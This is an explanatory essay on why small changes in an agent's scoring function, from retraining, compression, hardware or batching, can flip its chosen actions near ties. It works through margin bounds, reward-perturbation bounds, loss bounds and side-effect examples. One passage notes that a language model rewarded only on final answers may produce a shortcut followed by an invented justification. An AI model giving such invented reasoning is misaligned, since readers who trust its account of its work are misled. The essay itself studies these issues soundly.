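# Why small changes in an agent's scoring function can flip its chosen actions

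## Scores, choices and the margin between options

Many decision-making systems, from route planners to language models, score each option and choose the one with the highest score. Retraining the system on a little more data, or moving it to a different chip, can shift every score by a fraction of a percent. The choice itself either stays the same or switches to another option, and when the top two scores are almost equal, a very small shift can be enough to switch it.

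People who maintain these systems usually measure how much the scores changed, but they mostly care whether the system will still choose the same actions. Predicting those choices from the change in scores takes more care than it seems to.

### Two stages of a decision

A system, or *agent*, makes this kind of decision in two stages. It computes numbers, and then a rule turns them into an action. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains the split using the weather. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is prediction, while deciding whether to take an umbrella is a choice of action, and two people with the same forecast may reasonably choose differently.

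The second stage can change behaviour on its own. The guide compares two versions of an insurance company's classifier that compute the same probabilities. One flags a case when the probability passes 0.5, and the other flags it at around 0.02, so only the second flags cases with probabilities between those thresholds.

A *score* here means any number an agent gives an option before choosing. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the score is usually an estimate of how much reward an action will bring. In decision theory it is a utility. In a language model it is a *logit*, the raw number the model computes for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In this section, s(a) is the score of option a in a fixed situation, and s′(a) is the score that a changed version of the same agent gives it.

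Three rules for the second stage cover nearly everything that follows.

*Argmax*, or greedy choice, takes the option with the highest score. Lecture notes from McGill University describe it as the simplest way for a learning agent to act. At step t, the agent takes the action with the largest estimate Q_t(a), which is the average of the rewards that action has brought so far. Each new reward changes an estimate slightly, so small score changes occur in normal operation even when nobody modifies the agent.

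A *threshold rule* triggers an action if and only if a single score exceeds a fixed cut-off. The umbrella decision and fraud alarms both work this way.

A *softmax policy* chooses at random, with higher-scoring options more likely. The probability of option *a* is proportional to exp(s(*a*)/T), where T is a positive number called the *temperature*. Raising T makes the probabilities more equal. As T falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring option, and the policy approaches argmax. Language models commonly generate text this way, though many services also run them at or close to T = 0.

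### The margin

Suppose a route planner scores two roads, A at 0.501 and B at 0.499, and follows the argmax rule, so it takes A. An update then lowers A's score and raises B's, each by 0.002. The new scores are 0.499 and 0.501, and the planner takes B. If A had started at 0.9 and B at 0.1, the same update would have left them at 0.898 and 0.102, and the planner would still have taken A.

| Scores before (A, B) | Margin before | Change (A, B) | Scores after (A, B) | Road taken |
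|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501, 0.499 | 0.002 | −0.002, +0.002 | 0.499, 0.501 | A, then B |
| 0.501, 0.499 | 0.002 | +0.002, +0.002 | 0.503, 0.501 | A both times |
| 0.900, 0.100 | 0.800 | −0.002, +0.002 | 0.898, 0.102 | A both times |

No score moves by more than 0.002 in any of the three rows, so a reader can't tell from that limit alone which row describes the planner. The reader also needs to know the *margin*, which is the best option's score minus the second best's. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the action gap, and language model researchers often call it the top-two logit gap.

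The middle row shows that the direction of each change matters too. When both scores rise by the same amount, their order cannot change, however large the rise. The *score-change bound*, written ε, is the most that any single option's score may change. It is 0.002 in every row. The *span* is the largest score change minus the smallest, across options. It is 0.004 in the first and third rows and zero in the second. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) uses the span for language models because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities either. Under a threshold rule, however, adding a constant to every score can still change the choice. If the planner takes road A only when A's score exceeds 0.502, adding 0.002 to every score is enough to make it take that road. What matters under this rule is the distance between the score and the cut-off.

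A *flip* occurs when two versions of an agent choose different options in the same situation, as in the first row of the table. The *flip rate* is the share of situations in a stated collection in which a flip occurs. A route planner will have a lower flip rate in a town with one sensible road to each destination than in a grid of equivalent streets.

A *near-tie* is a situation whose margin is small enough for the score changes under discussion to overcome, so whether a pair of scores is a near-tie depends on ε. The pair 0.501 and 0.499 is a near-tie when ε is 0.002, but a safe win for A when ε is 0.0005. Whether a given ε is large depends in turn on the scale of the scores. If every score is multiplied by a hundred, argmax still picks the same road, but the margin is now 0.2, which a change of 0.002 cannot overcome.

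When an agent chooses between two actions, its estimated scores rank them correctly if the error in each is less than half the gap between the true scores (Farahmand, *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, 2011). Larger errors may lead the agent to pick the wrong action, but once the errors are below that threshold, further accuracy makes no difference to the choice. The same reasoning applies to an old and a new version of one agent. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states that a score change can alter the greedy action only where the action gap is at most twice the size of the change.

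Farahmand was interested in why agents with rather inaccurate scores often act almost perfectly. The reason is that in most of their decisions, the best option scores well above the next best. The same reasoning implies that when the gap is small, even a slight error in the scores can change which action the agent chooses.

A softmax policy responds less abruptly to the update than a policy that always picks the highest-scoring option. At T = 1, scores of 0.501 and 0.499 give road A a probability of 50.05%, which falls to 49.95% after the update. At T = 0.001, the same update takes A from about 88% to about 12%, because a softmax policy gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring option as the temperature falls. An agent that chooses at random can also take different roads on two runs without any change to its scores, so it makes more sense to compare probabilities than individual choices.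 The natural measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of options.

### Why small score changes matter

Deployed systems change all the time. Wu and Xu recommend a series of checks before a model takes over live traffic with new weights (the learned numbers inside a model), a new serving engine, a new number format or new hardware. Some of these changes leave the weights alone, but two programs that load identical weights will still usually return slightly different logits, because computers round their arithmetic and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

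Compression is another common source of small changes in scores. Engineers shrink a model to fit it into less memory, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. Some agents also alter themselves. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent's capability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. Those components can include whatever produces its scores.

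These are all examples of *functional drift*, a change in the scores or outputs an agent computes when its weights, code or hardware change. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026), which presents a method for teaching a network new tasks without making it worse at old ones, measures drift as how far a weight update moves the network's outputs on the old inputs, on average. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between a language model before and after further training.

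Yuan and colleagues set a ceiling on that average and describe it as a budget for "allowable behavioral change". That description is fair, at least on average, for a model that draws its answers at random from those distributions, because the probabilities are its behaviour. But if the same model always gives its top-scoring answer, we can't tell from the budget how many of its top answers have changed. Treating a change in scores as a change in behaviour is an easy mistake to make, and for most inputs it does no harm.

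Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, study programs that sort things into categories by estimating a probability for each category and choosing the most probable one. They warn that a learning method can have extremely stable probabilities, which hardly change when one example is removed from its training data, and still produce extremely unstable labels. Users act on the label, so a guarantee that the probabilities are stable may not be the one they need.

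Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, finds the same gap in reports on compression. Engineers usually report how far the compressed model moved from the original, as a KL divergence, but anyone relying on the original's outputs needs to know how many decisions changed. Felicio separates the damage into three steps: how far the probabilities moved, how that shift changed the choice of tokens, and how the changed tokens altered the answers. Each step can amplify or absorb the changes from the one before it.

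A flip at a near-tie may not matter much, because it swaps one option for another that scored almost as well. Farahmand points out that when the gap between two actions is negligible, so is the loss from picking the worse one. If the scores capture everything that matters and the two roads really are worth 0.501 and 0.499, it makes little difference which one the planner takes.

That argument holds only as far as the scores are complete. Two options can tie on the agent's scale and differ greatly on someone else's. For example, a delivery firm may have checked road A for low bridges but never checked road B. Sometimes the system is also required to keep making the same choices. Felicio gives the example of regression tests, which engineers run to confirm that a new version of a system does what the old one did. Such a test fails on a flip even if the new answer is just as good. The same applies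 to a safety evaluation of the old version that someone wants to rely on for the new one.

### What the evidence has to settle

Suppose an agent has changed, but none of its scores has moved by more than ε. How many of its actions may have changed, in which situations, and what else would we need to know about the agent to tell?

A mathematical proof can establish what must happen for every agent that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions may be hard to check or cover less than they appear to. For example, *MMLA* (2026) proves a limit on how far a chain of updates can shift an agent's choice probabilities, given a limit on each update. The proof applies to one fixed history of events at a time. The paper cautions that measurements made during the updates do not automatically cover histories that never came up, or the agent's side effects on the world. Certificates for self-modifying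 agents have similar limits. The formal guarantee in *SGM* (2025) covers one declared target and does not bound catastrophic losses outside the ordinary range of results.

Controlled experiments show what happens when one thing changes, and how often. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tested the effect of batching, the practice of running many users' requests through a language model together to save time. Each piece of text went through a small model twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed on all 32,640 token choices, while the batched run differed from them on 62. The agreement between the solo runs rules out ordinary variation between runs, leaving batching as the only explanation for the 62 flips. This rate comes from one model and one set of texts, so it should not be assumed to hold for others.

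Some problems in deployed services reach users despite safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained that the company runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and holds the different versions to "strict equivalence standards". One of the faults that led to the postmortem was a compiler bug on Google's chips, which affected a step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens. According to InfoQ (2025), the bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because the fault was in how tokens were selected after scoring, a check on the scores alone could have missed it.

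Cases like this show that such failures happen outside the laboratory. They are much weaker evidence of how often the failures happen or what causes them, because nobody holds everything else fixed in a live service, and the company that runs it decides what to publish. Anthropic's stated aim is that users get responses of the same quality on every platform, and two systems can meet that standard while giving different answers to the same question.

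## What can be proved in the worst case

If none of an agent's scores changes by more than ε, the highest score can't change by more than ε either, but a different option may now have it. Both facts have short proofs, which also show how large the top option's margin must be to guarantee that the choice stays the same.

### The top score and the top option

As before, s(a) is the score of option a before the change and s′(a) is its score afterwards. No option's score rises by more than ε, so the maximum rises by at most ε. The score of the option that was originally best falls by at most ε, so the maximum falls by at most ε. The maximum is therefore a *continuous* function of the scores, which means that its change can be made as small as desired by making the changes in the scores small enough.

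The argmax is not continuous. Suppose roads A and B both score exactly 0.5. Adding a millionth to either score makes that road the only best choice. The top score is almost the same whichever road gains, but the planner takes a different road. Even a much smaller gain would have this effect, because the planner has to choose one road or the other.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves a general version of this for agents that learn from rewards. If an agent has two or more equally good best actions in some situation, an arbitrarily small change to the rewards can make any one of them the only best action. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount, then calculates which rewards would produce the new values. Those rewards differ from the old ones by less than twice that amount.

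Choosing uniformly at random among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If m actions are tied, the agent chooses each with probability 1/m. After a tiny change raises one action's score above the others, the agent chooses that action with probability 1. The total variation distance between the two policies is (m − 1)/m, which is at least one half however small the change was.

A small change in reward can suddenly remove actions from the set of best actions, but it can't add one that was far behind. Xu explains this for language models, where the actions are next tokens. Only actions that were already close to the best can take over, and we can say exactly how close they must have been.

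### Why a margin above 2ε rules out a flip

Let a be the leading option and b any rival. After the change, a's score is at least s(a) − ε and b's score is at most s(b) + ε. Subtracting one from the other gives

s′(a) − s′(b) ≥ s(a) − s(b) − 2ε.

If the margin is greater than 2ε, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, so action a still scores highest and there is no flip. This holds for any number of options and any cause of the change.

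Farahmand proves the two-action case of this result, the half-the-gap rule. Anyone who has the old scores and a reliable ε can use the rule to list every situation where a flip is possible, without running the new version.

The 2 in this result cannot be made smaller. Suppose the leader scores 0.503, the runner-up scores 0.500, and ε is 0.002. The margin is 0.003, or 1.5ε. Lowering the leader's score by ε and raising the runner-up's by ε changes them to 0.501 and 0.502, which flips the choice. The same change flips the choice whenever the margin is below 2ε. If the margin is exactly 2ε, the change produces a tie, and the chosen action depends on how the agent breaks ties.

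A margin below 2ε means that some change of the permitted size would cause a flip, but a particular change may not. Many changes shift the scores of the top two options by similar amounts, so the 2ε test will flag many situations in which the agent's choice stays the same. The number of situations it flags depends on how often small margins occur, which varies by agent and task.

### A finer test based on the span

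The 2ε test allows for the worst combination of changes. Someone who knows more about the change can use a less demanding test. Let d(a) = s′(a) − s(a) be the change in option a's score. Then

s′(a) − s′(b) = [s(a) − s(b)] + [d(a) − d(b)].

The span is the largest change minus the smallest, so the second bracket can't fall below minus the span. A margin greater than the span therefore rules out a flip. Wu and Xu prove this form of the result for language models. They also note that the span is at most 2ε, so any margin that passes the 2ε test also passes the span test.

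The two tests can require very different margins. If an update raises road A's score by 0.050 and road B's by 0.052, then ε is 0.052 and the 2ε test requires a margin above 0.104. The span test requires only a margin above the span, which is 0.002. A planner with a margin of 0.01 fails the 2ε test but passes the span test, and it keeps its choice.

Even the span can overstate the risk of a flip. If a third road, C, scored far below the others and drops by another 0.2 in the same update, the span jumps to 0.252, though C was never going to win. The exact condition involves only pairs of options. A rival b overtakes a only if b's score rises, relative to a's, by more than a's old lead over b. The model that Wu and Xu tested scores 152,064 tokens at every step, so a large change in the score of a token with no chance of selection can easily dominate the span. When comparing two actual versions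 of a scoring function, it makes sense to check the few leading options directly and keep the general bounds for changes not yet measured.

Bounds on successive updates add up. Ten updates that each move scores by at most ε can together move a score by as much as 10ε, so only a margin above 20ε rules out a flip between the first version and the last.

### Threshold rules

An agent that follows a threshold rule needs a margin of only ε, half of what it would need if it chose between two actions by comparing their scores. Consider a fraud alarm that goes off when a transaction's score exceeds 0.5. If the score is more than ε away from 0.5, changing it by up to ε can't move it across the cut-off, so the alarm behaves as before. The margin is smaller because only the score changes, while the cut-off stays fixed. If the operators may also move the cut-off by up to ε, the required margin goes back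 to 2ε.

However, as with the planner that had a cut-off of 0.502, shared shifts no longer cancel, so the span can't be used to predict what the alarm will do.

Some yes-or-no decisions of this kind matter for safety. Wu and Xu mention that quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits, can change its answers to prompts where a decision such as whether to refuse is close.

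### From rewards to action values

So far ε has limited the change in the scores themselves. In reinforcement learning, people more often change the rewards. The agent's scores are long-run totals of reward, so a small change to each reward can add up to a large change in a score.

How much it adds up depends on the *discount factor*, γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its size, so an agent with γ close to 1 cares about the distant future. The *optimal action value* Q*(x, a) is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation x and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

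Q*(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ · (average over next situations y of max_b Q*(y, b)).

Here R(x, a) is the immediate reward. Now change each reward by at most ε, and let D be the largest change in any action value. The first term on the right moves by at most ε. In the second term, each maximum moves by at most D, because a maximum never moves further than the scores inside it, and the discount reduces this to γD. So D is at most ε + γD, which rearranges to

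D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

Xu gives this proof and describes the result as standard in dynamic programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with such equations. The result matches the total error when the reward is off by ε at every step forever, since ε + γε + γ²ε + … adds up to ε/(1 − γ).

If no reward changes by more than ε and the discount factor is γ, the optimal action stays the same in every state where its value under the old rewards exceeds that of the next-best action by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). This threshold grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For ε = 0.001, it is 0.02 at γ = 0.9 and 0.2 at γ = 0.99.

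| Discount factor γ | Largest shift in an action value | Margin that rules out a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | above 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | above 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | above 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 1 | above 2 |

At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the margin has to be 200 times the change in reward to guarantee that the chosen action stays the same. Some edits do require a margin that large. Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms and stay there forever. If an edit raises every reward on the way to one room and inside it by 0.001, and lowers every reward on the other side by 0.001, one action value rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1. This can flip the agent's choice if the margin was smaller than 0.2. If an edit raised some rewards and lowered others at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the values would move much less.

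Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best in a task that never ends, because all the action values rise by the same amount. It can change them if the agent can end the task itself. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small grid worlds in which an agent typically gets +50 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and −1 for every step, which encourages it to hurry. If each step's reward is raised by 2, the agent earns +1 per step and does best by putting off the goal until the 100-step limit is close.

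Xu's bound compares the exact optimum for the old rewards with the exact optimum for the new ones. Training a large network rarely reaches the exact optimum, and two training runs can produce different results even with identical rewards. The bound therefore describes how far the optimum moves, but not where training ends up.

### How much a flip can cost

When the margin is too small to rule out a flip, there is still a limit on how bad the new choice can be. Let the agent switch from a to b. By the new scores b is at least as good as a, and each of the two scores has moved by at most ε, so

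s(b) ≥ s′(b) − ε ≥ s′(a) − ε ≥ s(a) − 2ε.

The new choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the old one under the old scores. If the span is known, it can replace 2ε in this bound too.

An agent that makes many decisions can incur this loss repeatedly. By the early 1990s, researchers had started to replace exact tables of values with approximations, and it was unclear whether small errors could lead to arbitrarily bad performance. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) tightens an earlier result by Bertsekas and shows that the total loss is bounded. If an agent's estimate of every optimal action value is within ε of the truth and the agent acts greedily, its expected discounted total falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

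The proof starts from the situation where the shortfall, L, is largest. The greedy action there is worse than the best action by at most 2ε. One step later the agent is in some new situation, where its shortfall is at most L, and the discount reduces this to γL. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

Some agents estimate only how good each situation is and calculate an action's value by looking one step ahead with known rewards. Their errors enter one step later, so the limit is slightly lower, at 2γε/(1 − γ). *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same limit for agents that consider risk as well as the average outcome.

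A worst-case guarantee can be weak. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates that a 1% error in the value estimates can produce at most a 198% error in the value of the policy, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". The figure corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 0.99. In a task with no negative rewards, an agent can't lose more than 100% of the value available, so a bound of 198% of that value excludes no possible loss.

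A small example shows that the worst case can occur. An agent faces the same choice at every step, with γ = 0.99. Option A gives a reward of 0.002 and option B gives none. Choosing A for ever is worth 0.2, while choosing B once and A ever after is worth 0.198, so the margin is 0.002. An error of ε = 0.001 in each score, lowering A's and raising B's, produces a tie. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing B, it will choose B at every step, because the scores are the same each time. Choosing B once loses only 0.002, but choosing it for ever loses 0.2, which equals 2ε/(1 − γ) and is all the reward available.

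*Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2022) uses a similar example with two situations and points out that it is artificial. The margin in the example is chosen to match ε and shrinks along with it. In a real task the margins are fixed, so once the errors fall below half the margin in every situation, the loss drops to zero. The general bound can't reflect this because it must hold for every task.

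The result compares an agent's scores with the true optimal values, not with another version's scores. If two versions are both within ε of the true values, each falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), so their performance differs by no more than that. But two versions can be within ε of each other and both be badly wrong. For example, a planner might give scores of 0.501 and 0.499 to roads whose true values are 0.9 and 0.1. A tiny change in these scores could then flip the choice and reduce the value obtained by 0.8.

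It is also hard to tell how close an agent's scores are to the true values, which are usually unknown. Singh and Yee describe how to bound the error without them, by working out what the agent's estimated values imply one step ahead and comparing the result with the original estimates. If the largest discrepancy is δ, the error in the estimates is at most δ/(1 − γ). The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* combine this with the limit for situation values to show that the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 this bound is 19,800 times the discrepancy, so a measured discrepancy of 0.001 guarantees only that the loss is at most 19.8.

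When the rewards change by up to ε, the total reward of any fixed policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). If the agent becomes optimal for the new rewards, its new policy is at least as good on them as the old one, so on the old rewards it can be worse by at most twice that amount, 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 for the figures used above. Combining the earlier results, by applying Singh and Yee's bound to action values that have moved by ε/(1 − γ), gives a much weaker limit of 2ε/(1 − γ)², or 20.

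### Do flips between near-ties matter?

The 2ε limit on the cost of a flip puts a number on the earlier argument that flips between near-ties are harmless.

Sometimes a change in the chosen action does no harm. In Go or chess, Xu observes, the path matters little so long as the player reaches the goal. A program can switch between two winning moves without loss because the score covers everything that anyone wants from the program.

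Singh and Yee warn that losing only a little discounted reward doesn't necessarily mean an agent nearly succeeded. In a task whose only aim is to reach a goal, a low discount factor can make reaching it worth almost the same as never reaching it. When the discount factor γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth about a millionth. An agent that switches to a route that never reaches the goal therefore loses about a millionth of a point but fails the task. Singh and Yee advise choosing the size of rewards and the discount factor carefully, so that small numerical errors don't decide whether the agent meets its main objective.

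Omissions from the scoring function are a bigger problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. An objective that covers only part of the environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

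This can be put in the same terms as the bounds. Let h(a) be the worth of everything about option a that the score leaves out, so that its full worth is s(a) + h(a). A flip from a to b then costs

[s(a) − s(b)] + [h(a) − h(b)].

The first bracket is at most 2ε. Nothing limits the second, because ε measures changes in s and carries no information about h.

Leike and colleagues built a test world that shows how large the second bracket can be. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and the agent must push it to get past. The visible reward depends only on reaching the goal and the number of steps taken. A hidden performance measure also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, since the agent can't then put it back. Suppose someone changed the layout so that two routes took the same number of steps but only one left the box in a corner. The routes would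 tie on visible reward and differ by 10 on the hidden measure, so the slightest change in the agent's scores could switch it from the harmless route to the irreversible one.

In the actual layout the harmless route is longer, so an agent that follows the visible reward pushes the box the wrong way without any flip. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the problems where the visible reward leaves something out. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measures. An incomplete score causes harm even if the agent never changes. Flips add the possibility that an agent that has behaved well so far starts doing harm after an update that barely changed its scores.

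Language models provide examples closer to everyday use. Xu argues that if training rewards only a correct final answer, a sound chain of reasoning earns the same reward as a shortcut followed by an invented justification. People read a model's whole output, including the reasoning, so they would care a great deal which one it produced.

A defender of the argument can reply that the score is at fault in all these cases, not the flip. If a broken vase or a stuck box matters, it belongs in the score. Once it is included, the two options are no longer nearly tied, and the 2ε limit applies to everything that matters. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) offers some support for this view, suggesting that there is often a true reward function that fully specifies the agent's task where it will operate.

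The reply is right about where the fault lies, since with a complete score, a flip between near-ties would be nearly harmless by definition. But someone deciding whether to release a modified agent has to deal with the score it actually uses, and such scores are seldom complete. Turner and colleagues say that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalising all the possible side effects is hard. Amodei and colleagues consider the view that side effects are each designer's responsibility, but doubt that designers can feasibly identify and penalise every possible disruption in advance. They think general methods are worth looking for because many side effects are similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is nearly always bad).

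Several such methods change the score automatically. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. This reward falls when the agent breaks something. In the paper's small grid worlds, this avoided side effects better than the common approach of penalising irreversible actions. But it also gave the agent an incentive to interfere with other agents whose irreversible actions would make future tasks harder. To prevent this, the paper leaves out tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default course of action, such as doing nothing.

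A repair of this kind protects against flips only if the penalty opens a margin of more than 2ε between a harmless action and a harmful one that would otherwise tie. With the earlier figures, a reward change of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the penalty has to lower the harmful action's value by more than 0.2. A smaller penalty would put the two actions in the right order now, but the next update could reverse them.

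A flip won't always be for the worse. If the score ignores something, and nobody has examined either the old action or the new one, the new one is as likely to be better in that respect as worse. But people usually test an agent before they release it and correct the behaviour they dislike, so the remaining actions have passed a check that the alternatives may never have faced. Another reason to expect losses on average, given by Amodei and colleagues, is that side effects tend to disturb what people have already arranged to suit themselves.

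An agent can also use near-ties deliberately. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, let an agent give up a limited amount of reward on its main task to reduce side effects, and it learns which effects to avoid from human feedback or its own exploration. They call this limit the *slack*, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines as the maximum allowed deviation from the best expected reward on the main task. Among the policies within the slack, the agent chooses the one that does the least damage, so a slightly higher score on the main task no longer decides between near-tied policies. However, a small change in the scores can move a policy from just inside the limit to just outside it, and if that policy was the least damaging one available, the agent has to choose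 another.

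## How often near-ties occur: margin conditions and average-case bounds

If no score moves by more than ε, only situations with a margin of 2ε or less can flip. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the share of situations with such margins:

flip rate ≤ P(margin ≤ 2ε).

The probability refers to a stated collection of situations, such as all the trips the route planner handled last month. A log of its margins shows what share were 0.004 or less, and an update with ε = 0.002 could have flipped at most that share of the choices. The share has to be counted separately for a different month or town.

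To prove anything general, researchers have to assume something about how quickly small margins become rare. The usual *margin condition* is that for some constants c and ζ (the Greek letter zeta),

P(margin ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ζ for every t > 0.

Setting t = 2ε gives a flip rate of at most c(2ε)^ζ. When ζ is 1, the share of margins below t shrinks in proportion to t, as happens when margins are spread evenly near zero. A higher ζ means that tiny margins are rarer. With c = 1 and ζ = 0, the condition rules nothing out, because a probability can't exceed 1. The table shows the upper bound on the flip rate when c = 1.

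| Score-change bound ε | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

Farahmand, who brought the condition into reinforcement learning, chose this form to keep the analysis simple. Real margins need not follow a power law.

### Origins in classification

The condition comes from statistics, where Mammen and Tsybakov used a version of it in 1999 to study classification. A spam filter, for example, estimates the probability that a message is spam and flags the message if the estimate exceeds one half. A small error in the estimate changes the decision only if the true probability is close to one half.

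Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, assume that the true probability η satisfies P(0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, the filter disagrees with an ideal filter on at most a fraction C·δ^α of messages, excluding those where η is exactly 1/2. Its error rate exceeds the ideal filter's by at most 2C·δ^(1+α). This second bound is much smaller because the two filters disagree only on messages where η is close to 1/2, and the ideal filter gets almost half of those wrong too.

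Audibert and Tsybakov showed that if η varies smoothly and never comes close to one half, the excess error of classifiers of this type shrinks exponentially as the number of training examples, n, grows. This disproved a conjecture that no classifier's excess error could shrink faster than 1/n, and it contrasted with earlier work suggesting that classifiers of this type learn slowly.

Audibert and Tsybakov also show why such favourable cases are unusual. If η rises smoothly through one half in a region where messages are reasonably common, some messages must lie near the crossing point, so α can't be greater than 1. α can be larger if η touches one half without crossing it, but then the same answer is best almost everywhere.

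The same reasoning applies to an agent whose situations vary continuously. If heavier traffic gradually makes road B better than road A, the two roads will be almost equally good on some days. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that we should generally expect an exponent of 1 in such tasks. When the number of possible situations is finite, there is a smallest nonzero margin, so the exponent is infinite, although that margin may be too small for this to help in practice.

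### Farahmand's theorem

Farahmand's theorem covers an agent that chooses between two actions and estimates every optimal action value to within ε. It assumes that the gaps between the two actions' true values satisfy a margin condition across the situations that an optimal agent would visit in the long run.

The proof starts by bounding the average loss from a single decision. The half-the-gap rule implies that the agent can pick the worse action only where the gap is at most 2ε, so a wrong choice loses at most 2ε. The margin condition implies that gaps this small occur in at most c(2ε)^ζ of situations. The average loss per decision is therefore at most 2ε × c(2ε)^ζ = c(2ε)^(1+ζ).

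With c = 1, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent picks the worse action in at most 2% of situations and loses at most 0.02 each time, so its average one-step loss is at most 0.0004. Without the margin condition, the bound would be 0.02, fifty times as large.

In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) describe the trade-off behind this result, in which a larger gap makes a mistake less likely but more serious. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) conclude that noise in the estimates does most harm when the gap is about as large as the noise. They also warn that because learning agents compute some estimates from others, an error can spread from one situation to another and make a clearly inferior action look best.

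The second half of the proof adds up the losses over time. An agent that makes mistakes may end up in different situations from an optimal agent, so the theorem multiplies the one-step limit by a factor that measures how much more often any policy could visit a situation than the optimal policy does. If every policy visited each situation as often as the optimal policy, this factor would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the total loss would be at most 0.04, compared with a worst-case limit of 2. But if some policy can reach situations that the optimal policy never visits, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

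Farahmand illustrates the effect with a chain of 500 states and γ = 0.95. The agent uses value iteration, which improves its estimates in repeated rounds. After k rounds, the error in the estimates had shrunk in proportion to γ^k, while the loss had shrunk roughly as γ^(1.85k), the rate the theorem would give for a ζ of about 0.85. Earlier theory guaranteed only that the loss would shrink at the same rate as the error. Forty-five more rounds cut the error about tenfold and the loss about seventyfold.

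Hu and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of actions, for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. They also ran a simulation with two actions and 64 to 512 recorded steps. Earlier analyses guaranteed that the loss would shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of steps, but the measured loss shrank roughly as 1/n (the fitted exponent was −0.96, with a 75% confidence interval of ±0.08). A margin exponent of ζ = 1 explains this, because the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n and the loss shrinks as the square of that error.

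*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, published in September 2026, proves that the exponent in such bounds can't be improved. The paper covers agents that choose by looking one step ahead, and Λ bounds the error in any action's score. Part of that error arises because the network that picks the actions keeps changing while its target scores come from a frozen copy. Under a margin condition with exponent α, the one-step loss is of order Λ^(1+α/p), where p determines how the loss is averaged over situations. The ordinary average has p = 1, giving Farahmand's exponent of 1 + α. The root mean square, which gives large losses more weight, has p = 2 and an exponent of 1 + α/2.

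To show that the exponent is sharp, the paper constructs tasks that attain it. In a simple version, the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error lowers the better action's score and raises the other's, each by Λ, so the choice switches when the gap is below 2Λ. With Λ = 0.01, 2% of choices switch, and the average loss is 0.0002, half the limit of 0.0004. The loss is proportional to Λ², so no proof could establish a higher exponent for every task. The construction covers a single decision, and the paper leaves open whether losses over many steps can also be as bad as the combined bound allows.

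### Exact ties

Farahmand's assumption bounds only the probability of small gaps greater than zero: P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ζ. It leaves out exact ties because equally good actions have the same value, but a small change in the scores can still flip which one the agent chooses.

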